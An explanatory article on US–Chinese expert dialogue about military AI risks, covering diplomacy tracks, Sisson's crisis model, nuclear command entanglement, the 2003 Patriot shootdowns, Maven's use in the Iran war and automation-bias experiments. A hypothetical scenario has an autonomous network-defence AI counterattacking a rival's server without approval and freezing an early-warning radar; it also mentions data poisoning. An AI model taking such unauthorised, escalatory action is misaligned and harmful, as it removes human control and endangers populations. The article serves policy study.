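# Expert dialogue between major powers on the risks of military AI

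## Military AI, the kinds of talks, and the terms used

Expert dialogue on military AI is a kind of unofficial diplomacy. Scholars, retired officers, former officials and engineers from rival countries, mainly the United States and China, meet in private to discuss what could go wrong as their armed forces adopt AI. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one such dialogue since 2019. In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold their own talks on AI.

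The main danger these experts discuss is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side misreads an accident or a limited act, although neither side wanted it to grow. The American participants' glossary (Brookings, 2024) uses the term "unintentional escalation" for cases in which a state crosses a threshold its rival considers significant, or provokes the rival into crossing one, without meaning or expecting to.

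### What armed forces use AI for

Military AI is any AI that armed forces use. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, lists intelligence work, decision support, targeting recommendations, command and control, autonomous movement and target-finding, and routine office work.

In surveillance, AI appeals to militaries because it is fast. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms, issued a call for proposals titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, which closed on 24 September 2026. The software must merge live video, satellite images, radar data and classified reports into one picture of threats from space and missiles within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. DIU also wants the results in a form that other machines can act on directly, with or without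 an analyst in between.

An AI decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human who decides. The American example is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who said the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The United States fought a war with Iran between those dates, and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, roughly 340 a day. The figure does not show how many of those targets the software had proposed. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool built on AI agents, which are programs that carry out a chain of tasks on their own.

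At that pace, it becomes hard to say how much the human is deciding. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes this bias as both trusting an automated system's output too readily and overlooking signs of trouble that the system has not flagged.

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's definition, which Brookings adopts, includes weapons that a human supervisor can override. Israel's Harpy, an old and simple example, circles over an area until it detects a working radar, then dives into it. An uncrewed aircraft is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. In June 2026 the US Air Force gave the companies Anduril and General Atomics contracts to build its first "drone wingmen", uncrewed jets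 that accompany piloted ones. Whether such an aircraft counts as an autonomous weapon depends on who or what picks its targets.

In cyber operations, AI searches software for flaws. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a contest that ended in August 2025 in which AI systems found and repaired flaws in widely used programs without human help. An attacker can run the same search on an enemy's programs and leave the flaws unrepaired. Military AI can also be attacked. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) warns of data poisoning, in which an enemy secretly tampers with the data a system learns from so that the system later behaves wrongly.

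The most sensitive use is in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. American early-warning systems already detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, and human operators interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to help the US Space Force discard false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. The United States and China affirmed in 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement does not mention software of this kind, which leaves that decision to people but affects the information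 they receive.

Human control is the requirement that a person make a given decision, with enough time and information to refuse. There is no agreement on how much is enough. Brookings names three conditions for human control of weapons: operators make conscious, well-informed decisions; they know enough about the target and the weapon to be sure that the attack is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, along with the operators' training, make their control effective. An officer who has a few seconds to approve a recommendation is formally in charge but may not meet the first two conditions. The third depends on testing and evaluation (often written TEVV), the procedures a military uses to check that a system works as intended before and during use.

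### Three kinds of talks

Diplomats sort talks into numbered tracks by how official they are. Track 1 talks are official and bring together government representatives. The U.S. State Department's *Formal diplomacy* describes them as running through the traditional channels of written documents, meetings, summits, and visits. Because the representatives speak for their states and can commit them, they choose their words carefully.

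Semi-official talks, or Track 1.5, bring together serving officials and outside experts. The officials attend in a private capacity and cannot make commitments for their governments, but they can report what they hear directly to their offices. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which Congress founded to work on ending conflicts, sees candour as the advantage of these talks. In private, an official can go beyond the government's talking points and float a "trial balloon", an idea that the government may want to test before committing to it.

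Unofficial expert dialogue, or Track 2, includes no serving officials. *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy*, a paper by NCAFP, which convenes such meetings, cites former US defence secretary William Perry's definition of Track 2 as a dialogue between non-officials designed to fill the gap in the official one. Participants can promise only their own work, such as a joint paper, a draft text or a briefing for their government. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, traces the practice to the tensest years of the Cold War; the American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the name in 1981. Talks can move between tracks, as did the negotiations behind the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which started as Track 2 and finished as Track 1.

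In practice, the two less official kinds of talks are hard to tell apart. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a study by Founders Pledge, finds the label "Track 1.5" of little use. Founders Pledge is a charity that has helped pay for several US–China dialogues, including the Brookings one. Participants on both sides expect to brief their governments afterwards, and Chinese participants attend only with the Communist Party's permission. The label makes little difference to what anyone can promise, since neither format binds a state, but it does affect how many steps an idea must go through to reach someone who can act on it.

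### Confidence-building and arms control

Talks can aim at arms control or at confidence-building measures. Arms control limits forces, through a treaty that caps or bans some weapon. Because each side might gain by cheating, the treaty needs verification, a way for each to check that the other complies. New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 a side and provided for inspections of bases. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as giving notice of a military exercise, that makes one side's conduct easier for its rival to understand without limiting forces.

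Lonergan classifies what the United States and China agreed in September 2026 as confidence-building measures. They include the AI incident channel, a line of communication for warnings about AI incidents. The White House uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, where China uses "AI". Lonergan argues that the channel and the accompanying dialogue would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them, and that they have no means of enforcement or verification.

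These measures are modest for technical as well as political reasons. Satellites can count missile silos, but software is much harder to check from outside, as Founders Pledge observes. Although the computing hardware it needs may leave traces, two drones can look identical when only one carries the code to choose its own targets. A limit on that code would be difficult to police, whereas a promise to give notice of an incident requires no inspection. However, a government can break such a promise, or stay quiet, without anyone being able to prove it.

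### The security dilemma

The security dilemma is the usual explanation for why a country that wants only to be safe needs to reassure others. The political scientist John Herz introduced the term in 1950. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) starts from a world of separate groups with no authority above them. Each must worry about attack, so each gathers power to protect itself, which makes the others less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst". Since no group ever feels entirely safe, the cycle continues. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) gives the modern version, in which a state builds arms, puts forces on alert or finds new allies, its rivals respond in kind, and hostility grows until neither side is better off than before.

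Military AI fits the pattern closely. Some nuclear powers keep missiles on mobile launchers so that enough would survive a surprise attack to strike back. The Arms Control Association points out that swarms of reconnaissance drones, and algorithms that process radar and satellite data, could together make those launchers much easier to find. A state might build such a system purely for defence, to know where the threat is. But the country that owns the launchers would see its ability to retaliate at risk, and might put more warheads on missiles it could launch on warning of an attack. Both countries would then have less time to find out whether a warning was false.

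Founders Pledge cites the Soviet response to the Nixon administration's decision to give up biological weapons, which Soviet officials suspected was a trick. Ken Alibek, a defector who had worked in the Soviet programme, recalled taking the defensive research that continued at Fort Detrick in Maryland as evidence of a larger offensive effort. The Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Founders Pledge suggests that more contact between experts might have shown that the American work was defensive. This suggestion relies on the testimony of defectors and cannot be tested, but the case illustrates the kind of mistake that expert dialogue is meant to correct.

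The theory describes states that want safety, which limits every argument for talks. If one state instead wants territory or dominance, its rival is right to fear it, and understanding its intentions better will not reassure the rival. Founders Pledge accepts this, and considers a dialogue useful if it reveals that the other side cannot be trusted.

### The case for expert dialogue, in steps

The argument for holding such talks runs as follows.

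1. An accident with military AI can harm both sides, including the side whose system worked properly, so both have a reason to prevent one.
2. Neither side can see alone how the other would read an accident.
3. Officials cannot explore the question together without seeming to commit their governments.
4. Experts outside government can, because they commit no one.
5. What the experts work out can reach the people who decide.

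If all five hold, expert dialogue can reduce a danger that official talks alone would leave in place.

In 2026, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a flawed intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with the help of AI, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which relays a CNN story based on four anonymous sources. Keating notes that how the analyst used AI remains unknown, so it is uncertain how much the software contributed to the error. The case shows that a wrong report can bring two nuclear powers close to a clash without any weapon malfunctioning.

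On the second step, Founders Pledge cites a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that officials in Washington and Beijing were regularly frustrated when the other side failed to understand a message they thought was simple and clear. When the reply was unfriendly, they attributed it to hostile intent. Officials can't easily clear this up by asking questions, because a question can sound like a statement of position. For example, an American diplomat might ask what China would do if a software fault caused a drone to stray over a missile base. A Chinese counterpart may hear a confession, an excuse prepared in advance, or an offer to negotiate.

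A retired general or a computer scientist can ask the same question as an exercise. USIP finds that the absence of officials sometimes makes discussion more open and an impasse easier to break. But organisers told Founders Pledge that Chinese participants often read prepared statements in formal sessions and speak more candidly outside them.

Critics of expert dialogue dispute different steps. Those who say the experts lack influence dispute the fifth step, that ideas reach the people who decide. Supporters agree that the dialogue's success depends on this step. USIP holds that unofficial talks do best when they have some connection to the formal policy process, and Founders Pledge advises against funding talks that have none.

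The objection from secrecy is to the fourth step. Experts who are free to discuss anything may still lack the facts worth discussing, because those who know how a warning system behaves are bound not to tell. This secrecy reflects the transparency–security trade-off, in which information that reassures a rival may also help it defeat the system described. If a military revealed the confidence level at which its software reports an incoming missile, a rival could judge the risk of a false alarm, but it could also design a missile that the software would rate just below that level.

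Others object that a rival will exploit the talks. They dispute the argument's first step, that a shared danger implies a shared purpose. A government can fear an accident and still use the talks to collect intelligence, exaggerate its own capabilities or persuade the other side to slow down. One person Founders Pledge interviewed described some dialogues as "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other bodies.

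## How a machine error can become a crisis between states

An error in military software becomes an international problem only when another state feels its effects and has to decide what caused them. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Melanie Sisson, an American member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, divides that process into four phases. Brookings published the model with replies from another American participant, Colin Kahl, and two Chinese ones, Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian.

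### Sisson's four phases

Sisson defines an AI-powered military crisis as an interaction between states that passes through initiation, action, effect and response. At initiation, either AI-enabled equipment fails or a government, knowingly or not, uses it in a provocative or dangerous way. The action is what the equipment then does. The effect is death or injury to civilians, or damage to infrastructure, military forces or the environment. In the response, the harmed state may limit the damage at home, engage the military it blames, or retaliate.

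A rival can see an action but usually not what initiated it. A drone that crosses a border because its navigation failed flies the same path as one that was ordered across. Sisson lists seven kinds of initiation, three technical failures and four government uses. "Disruption" covers corrupting, distorting, denying or flooding a system, and "destruction" can be physical or digital. Sisson gives no examples of these categories.

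| Source | Sisson's category | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | Identifiable error in the AI model | A model trained on daylight images labels a fishing boat as a missile boat at dusk, and engineers later find out why |
| Technical failure | Unidentifiable error (a "black box" model, or malicious AI) | A targeting model that passed its tests begins to rank ambulances as military vehicles, and nobody can explain it |
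| Technical failure | Unintentional signal distortion | Sunlight reflecting off high cloud looks like rocket exhaust to a satellite |
| Government use | Intentional disruption | A state feeds false echoes to a rival's radar so that its software tracks aircraft that do not exist |
| Government use | Intentional destruction | AI-guided drones blow up a radar station |
| Government use | Accidental or unauthorised disruption | Malware meant for a supply database spreads to an air-traffic network |
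| Government use | Accidental or unauthorised destruction | A local commander sends out an armed drone boat without permission, and it sinks a patrol vessel |

Sun wants to distinguish more clearly between errors that engineers can understand and errors that they cannot. Engineers can understand errors caused by flawed algorithms, bad data or disconnected sensors, and a military could log these by type and impact. Errors from an opaque model provide less to log, so Sun suggests recording each case in which the model's output departs far from what operators expected, such as a missile-defence system failing to recognise an incoming missile, and looking for patterns in regular reports. This would help a military learn about its own equipment, but it would help a rival only if the military shared what it learned.

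The phases can also form a loop. If the harmed state responds with its own AI-enabled equipment, that equipment may itself fail or provoke the other state, and the response to one crisis then initiates the next. Sisson warns that such a spiral could get out of control.

### A false alarm, minute by minute

Suppose two nuclear-armed countries, A and B, have had warships facing each other in a disputed strait for a week. Country A guards its military networks with an AI system that is allowed to act without waiting for approval. One evening, A's engineers install a software update at a satellite ground station.

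*02:00, initiation.* The update changes the pattern of the station's data traffic. The AI system, trained on the old pattern, classifies the new one as an intrusion and traces it to a server in country B. There has been no attack, and an engineer with the maintenance record could find the error within the hour. The duty officer could dismiss the alarm at once, but only if they knew about the update and how often earlier updates had set off the same alarm. The tension that week makes dismissal less likely. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, argues that a state worried about cyberattack will tend to assume the worst about ambiguous signs during a crisis, and that operators have a motive to blame an enemy for a breakdown they would otherwise have to answer for.

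*02:01, action.* The system blocks the suspicious traffic, which affects only A's own network. It then floods the server in B with requests to knock it offline, so the error now affects another state. A supervisor watching the screen has a few seconds to cancel the attack, and would need to know what else depends on that server, information that is scarce. Acton points out that predicting the side effects of a cyber operation takes detailed intelligence about the target network and its connections, and that the attacker can seldom test the weapon beforehand.

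The server also carries data from one of B's early-warning radars, and at 02:03 the radar picture at B's command post freezes. No one is hurt, and no one in A knows about the freeze.

*02:04, response.* B's defensive software connects the frozen radar with the flood of traffic from A and reports an attack on the early-warning system. To B's duty officer, this could be the start of a nuclear strike, since an attacker might well blind the radars first. The officer needs to know whether A was aiming at the radar and whether a person in A ordered the operation. Analysts might determine whether the radar was the target by studying the traffic and any code that came with it, but Acton warns that such analysis can take longer than the decision it is meant to inform. Only A can establish whether a person gave the order, and A's officers may still believe that their system only blocked an intruder.

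At 02:09, B's software jams the satellite link that the flood seems to come from. B's commander accepts a recommendation to move mobile missile launchers out of their bases, where an attack could easily destroy them. The commander could wait instead, but would first need to know whether B's other radars still work and show an empty sky.

*02:15.* A sees the jamming as a real attack, which seems to confirm the false alarm from 15 minutes earlier. A's image-analysis software detects the launchers on the road and flags a possible preparation to fire. The chain is back at initiation, now with nuclear forces involved. The two leaders can still stop it if A's leader learns that A's own system acted first, and B's leader is told this and believes it. The US–Chinese AI incident channel is meant to carry such messages.

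In the example, an operation has a larger effect than anyone intended, which is one of three mechanisms that Acton describes. The other two would fit the same timetable. B might have found A's spying software in the radar network and mistaken it for a weapon, or blamed A for a third party's attack. In all three cases, Acton notes, the state that sets off the escalation may think it has done something fairly harmless.

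Studies of cyber conflict provide real evidence against the example's jump at 02:09 from a cyber incident to the movement of missiles. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, reviews studies of large sets of cyber incidents, cyber operations within wars, war games and survey experiments. They suggest that crises involving cyber operations are not more violent, and that these operations sometimes calm them. Researchers offer several reasons, including that the physical damage is usually slight and temporary and that people react to it less emotionally than to a bombing. But the evidence comes largely from incidents that did not touch nuclear forces, and the article concludes that the most dangerous cyberattacks are those that corrupt the data leaders rely on, a group that includes a frozen radar.

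### What AI adds to older accidents

Radars gave false alarms, and officers misread them, long before machine learning. AI changes the problem in four ways, of which speed has drawn the most attention. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, raised the possibility of a "flash war". He was drawing an analogy with flash crashes, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse before anyone can step in. An article in Foreign Policy (2018) observed that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use to suspend trading when a price moves too quickly. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania adds that trading programs operate under common rules, while military systems will face opponents in unstructured conditions.

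The analogy holds best for cyber operations, where a program can flood a server in milliseconds. Physical warfare is slower, since a launcher takes minutes to leave its garage and a fleet takes days to cross an ocean. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study of American nuclear command systems, argues that well-designed software could even give leaders more time to confer by making warning data clearer. It is less certain that they would use the time that way. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, even a reliable warning can push governments into visible action before they understand it. RSIS recommends that they distinguish internal alerts and reversible preparations from moves that a rival can see. In the example, B's alert at 02:04 was internal, but A's satellites could see the launchers at 02:09.

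Errors in large AI models can also be hard to explain. A technician can find the burnt part in a failed mechanical relay, but a model may give a wrong answer for reasons that its own developers cannot reconstruct, let alone a duty officer. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying, who expects this lack of transparency to make officials doubt a system's decisions in an emergency. An officer who cannot tell whether the system is right may trust a false alarm or dismiss a true one.

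AI also makes it harder to tell whether anyone ordered an act. A government can ask a pilot who strays over a border what happened, but when an autonomous aircraft strays, the cause may be an order, a fault or a hacker who has taken over the controls, and its owner may need days to find out. Even an honest explanation is hard to believe, because a government could also blame a software malfunction after a deliberate attack. Sun therefore wants crisis channels to include a technical way to tell a genuine failure from a hostile act. That would probably require the country that owns the system to hand over records of how it behaved, which its military would have strong reasons to keep secret.

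Finally, copies of the same software share the same faults. A thousand drones running one model may all misread the same unusual object, whereas two tired radar operators are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Shared faults weaken a standard protection against false alarms, the requirement that independent sensors agree. Suppose a satellite and a radar each wrongly report a missile once in 1,000 readings. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong together once in a million readings. If instead one AI model interprets both, and a flaw in the model causes a tenth of each sensor's errors and affects both readings at once, they will be wrong together about once in 10,000 readings, a hundred times as often, and the operators will still see two sensors in agreement.

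Testing could uncover some of these faults, but competition discourages it. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argues that although military AI does not meet the usual definition of an arms race, the belief that there is one could lead states to cut testing short and field accident-prone systems.

### Why nuclear command is the worst place for such a chain

In nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), leaders have the least time to correct an error and no way to undo its consequences. Hays estimates that they would have 15 to 30 minutes' warning of an intercontinental missile attack, but only a few minutes' warning of missiles fired from submarines or from within the region. In that time, American officers and leaders would hold one conference to assess the warning, another to confirm the attack and coordinate a response, and a last one to oversee sending any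 order.

Neighbouring countries have even less time. In May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan's Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said there were 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to react faster.

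Su and colleagues report a common concern that history offers too few nuclear crises to train a model on. A model that assesses whether a nuclear attack has begun would therefore have to rely on simulations and on judgments about what a real attack would look like.

In a 2024 statement, the US and China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The retired American general Jack Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, is more worried about the information that reaches the people who decide. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, and a far larger number of ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed into them. An AI model in one of these tools may make a small error, the error may pass uncorrected into a second model, and the leaders who receive the resulting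 intelligence may not know that AI contributed to it. Automation bias, which grows under stress, makes it less likely that anyone will check. Shanahan fears that a crisis may leave no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence, and he wants governments to trace its influence beforehand.

In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. The boundary between NC3 and those systems is unclear. For example, Northrop Grumman's missile-track software works on early-warning data, which American doctrine treats as part of nuclear command.

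The mixing of nuclear and conventional forces, which specialists call entanglement, goes beyond AI. The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, distinguishes missiles and aircraft that can carry either kind of warhead, nuclear and conventional forces that share bases and support, and non-nuclear weapons that can threaten nuclear forces or their command systems. The American AEHF satellites, an example of shared support, had to meet the strict standards of nuclear command, but according to Hays they mostly carry conventional messages.

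In a conventional war, an enemy would have good reason to attack such satellites. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, uses the term "incidental attack" for a non-nuclear strike on a shared command system whose purpose is to weaken the conventional forces that rely on it. The strike damages the nuclear command system too, and the victim cannot easily tell which purpose the attacker had in mind. Acton gives four reasons why the danger is growing:

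- Anti-satellite, cyber and precision weapons are better able to reach command systems.
- The United States, and probably Russia and China, rely more on shared ones.
- American cost-cutting since the Cold War has left fewer backups.
- All three countries are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on an enemy's command systems.

Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* quotes Acton on China's DF-26 missile, which can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If American forces attacked DF-26s they believed were conventional, and some carried nuclear warheads, a successful attack would destroy part of China's nuclear arsenal by mistake. Image-recognition software that finds launchers faster would make such an attack easier, but it might not be able to tell what a missile carries.

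Entanglement makes the radar in the worked example so dangerous. Acton noted that, as of 2020, stated American policy explicitly left open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command systems. If the United States were in B's position, a software fault could therefore look like an act for which it had threatened nuclear retaliation.

In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa (2021) call this whole line of argument exaggerated. They say it rests on a false dilemma, that leaders who fear for their nuclear weapons must "use them or lose them". They argue that leaders rarely if ever face only those two choices, and that starting a nuclear war is a poor way to avoid the damage of one. They add that nuclear-armed states used and threatened dual-capable systems during the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the India–Pakistan rivalry, and no leader chose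 nuclear escalation as a result. They conclude that the United States can keep building such systems and targeting those of its rivals.

The strike near Rawalpindi, four years after they wrote, fits their argument because it also ended without nuclear use. But the argument is much weaker against the slower route that Acton describes, in which a frightened state issues nuclear threats or disperses its launchers, and so makes nuclear use more likely later. No one in the worked example decides to start a nuclear war. The historical record is also short and contains few crises in which AI systems on both sides supplied the warnings. It is a good reason to doubt sudden escalation to nuclear war, but it gives less reason to dismiss the risk from a chain of defensive steps that each side misreads.

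Sun considers separating nuclear from conventional systems, an apparent remedy, often technically infeasible and possibly counterproductive. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* gives one reason it could be counterproductive. An attacker who knows that a network serves only nuclear forces can be more certain of what an attack on it would achieve, and so may be more tempted to strike first deliberately. Sun would rather improve the means of judging, as events unfold, whether a failure or a launcher's movement has a nuclear purpose.

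### Ranking the risks

Governments cannot address every failure in every system at once, so Sisson asks how the United States and China might agree on an order. A familiar method is to calculate risk as the probability of an event multiplied by the seriousness of its effects:

Risk = Probability × Seriousness

The ranking of risks depends on their probability, which is hard to estimate. Suppose that an AI-related nuclear exchange would kill 100 million people, and that collisions between drone boats kill ten people a year. If the chance of the exchange is one in a million each year, the expected number of deaths is 100 a year, and the exchange ranks above the collisions. If the chance is one in 100 million, the expected number is one a year, and it ranks below them. No one has the data to choose between those probabilities. Sisson finds no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of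 even a broad category of AI crisis, and Sun calls the probability "incalculable" because there are too few records of real AI failures in military settings.

A second method counts the foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of system, such as surveillance, command or cyber, could cause a crisis. This gives each kind a relative weight without using probabilities. Sun likes that the method considers particular settings, such as a land border or disputed waters, which the two countries could use as cases for joint exercises. But the count leaves out whatever the experts fail to foresee, and it depends on how finely they divide the scenarios. A group with many cyber specialists will probably think of more ways for cyber systems to fail.

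Sisson's remaining method ranks systems by how soon they will be ready for military use. Sun finds this the most practical of the three because it directs attention to technology close to deployment. But a technology that looks immature may suddenly come into use, and Sisson acknowledges that forecasts of readiness need constant updating.

Sun's hybrid ranks mature, near-term applications first and monitors emerging ones so that the order can change. The network-defence system in the worked example would rank high, because militaries could field such software now. AI that advises a leader on nuclear options would go on the watch list, although an error there could do far more damage. The hybrid's weak point is that this ranking leaves out seriousness, which has to be considered somewhere. Hays, for example, sorts uses of AI within NC3 by consequence alone, rating launch decisions driven by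 unverified models as high-risk, message routing that might bypass key officials as medium-risk, and maintenance scheduling as low-risk. Sisson's scheme allows such methods to be combined, and Sisson claims no greater confidence in one than in another.

Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, values the ranking exercise partly because it is academic and technical, and so a manageable starting point for two countries that distrust each other. Sun is more cautious, arguing that even the best ranking will not bring stability without political trust and legal norms. Sisson agrees, and says the model is meant to be useful rather than predictive, and to give people in both countries something to work from "when the time is right".

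## What incidents and experiments show about the risks

No crisis between major powers is publicly known to have started with an AI error, so nobody can measure how often such errors would cause one. The closest case is the near-boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026, and the account of it comes from anonymous sources. The other evidence is indirect and comes from accidents in wars against weaker opponents and from experiments in which people or language models respond to an invented crisis.

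### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and its crew either approves each shot or lets the system fire by itself. On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet over Iraq and killed its pilot.

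The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's report on the accident (2004) found that the criteria for this class were meant to cover such missiles worldwide and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The battery also sent an electronic query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. It got no reply, and investigators suspected a fault in the Tornado's equipment. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which made it hard to check their picture of the sky against anyone else's, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. They fired in self-defence. The report concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

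Commanders had told crews to keep their launchers on standby, according to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). The computer then classified the Hornet as a ballistic missile, and an officer who saw this ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so the system fired without a separate order.

In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also found that Patriot batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so few missiles among so many friendly aircraft, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. If every flight had passed a battery and the computer had mistaken one in 10,000 for a missile, about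 four of its 13 warnings, or nearly a third, would have been for friendly aircraft.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, set off by an error in an automated aid and made worse by a habit of defaulting to automated settings. The accidents are good evidence that human approval can fail as a safeguard when the person has a minute to decide and no second source of information. They are weaker evidence about modern AI, because Patriot's computer followed rules that people had written. Investigators could therefore find the rule at fault, which may be impossible with a large learned model. The victims were also allies, who did not suspect a deliberate attack. If a battery shot down a Chinese aircraft in the same way, China might not believe that it was an accident.

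### Maven and the strike on Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was a much larger test of AI in targeting. Palantir's Maven Smart System gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, according to press reports cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). Before the war, about 20 people in a US Army corps had used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Such a large cut in staff may also remove people who would have noticed a mistake.

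*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November, almost nine months after the war began.

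At the time, Maven reportedly used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The officials' account and Palantir's denial could both be true. If a database wrongly lists a building as a military site, software that works as designed will pass the error on faster than human staff would. The harm then comes from the speed, which leaves people less time to ask how old the information is. But without the inquiry's findings, nobody outside the government can tell whether this happened at Minab or whether AI contributed at all.

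The case is also an imperfect guide to an encounter between the United States and China. Iran was already at war and had no nuclear weapons, so the strike did not raise the question that matters most in a crisis between nuclear powers, which is whether a wider attack has begun. The delay in explaining the strike is still relevant, because a rival whose school or command post had been hit would want an explanation within hours.

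### How people use a machine's advice

The Patriot crews are a small sample of cases that ended badly, so they don't show how common automation bias is. To find out, Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, China, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Sweden, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The Chinese and Russian samples included only city residents.

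Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

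Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. The estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for people with some, and was 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI and trust it without knowing its limits.

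Switching was not always a mistake, however, because the advice was sometimes right. In the practice rounds, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, barely better than chance. For someone that unsure, following a well-tested system is sensible. The curve therefore shows which people rely on AI, but it is only indirect evidence of who relies on it too much.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy for future US Army officers, and measured errors. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's advice against the picture.

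| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of all trials counted) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice (share of all trials counted) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as comparable members of the public to make an error by following the machine's advice. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the machine was well tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, whereas testing made little difference to how often the public changed theirs. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may be the reason, although the experiment cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task to begin with, averaging 77 percent in practice against the public's 52 percent, but the difference in errors remained after a statistical adjustment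 for this.

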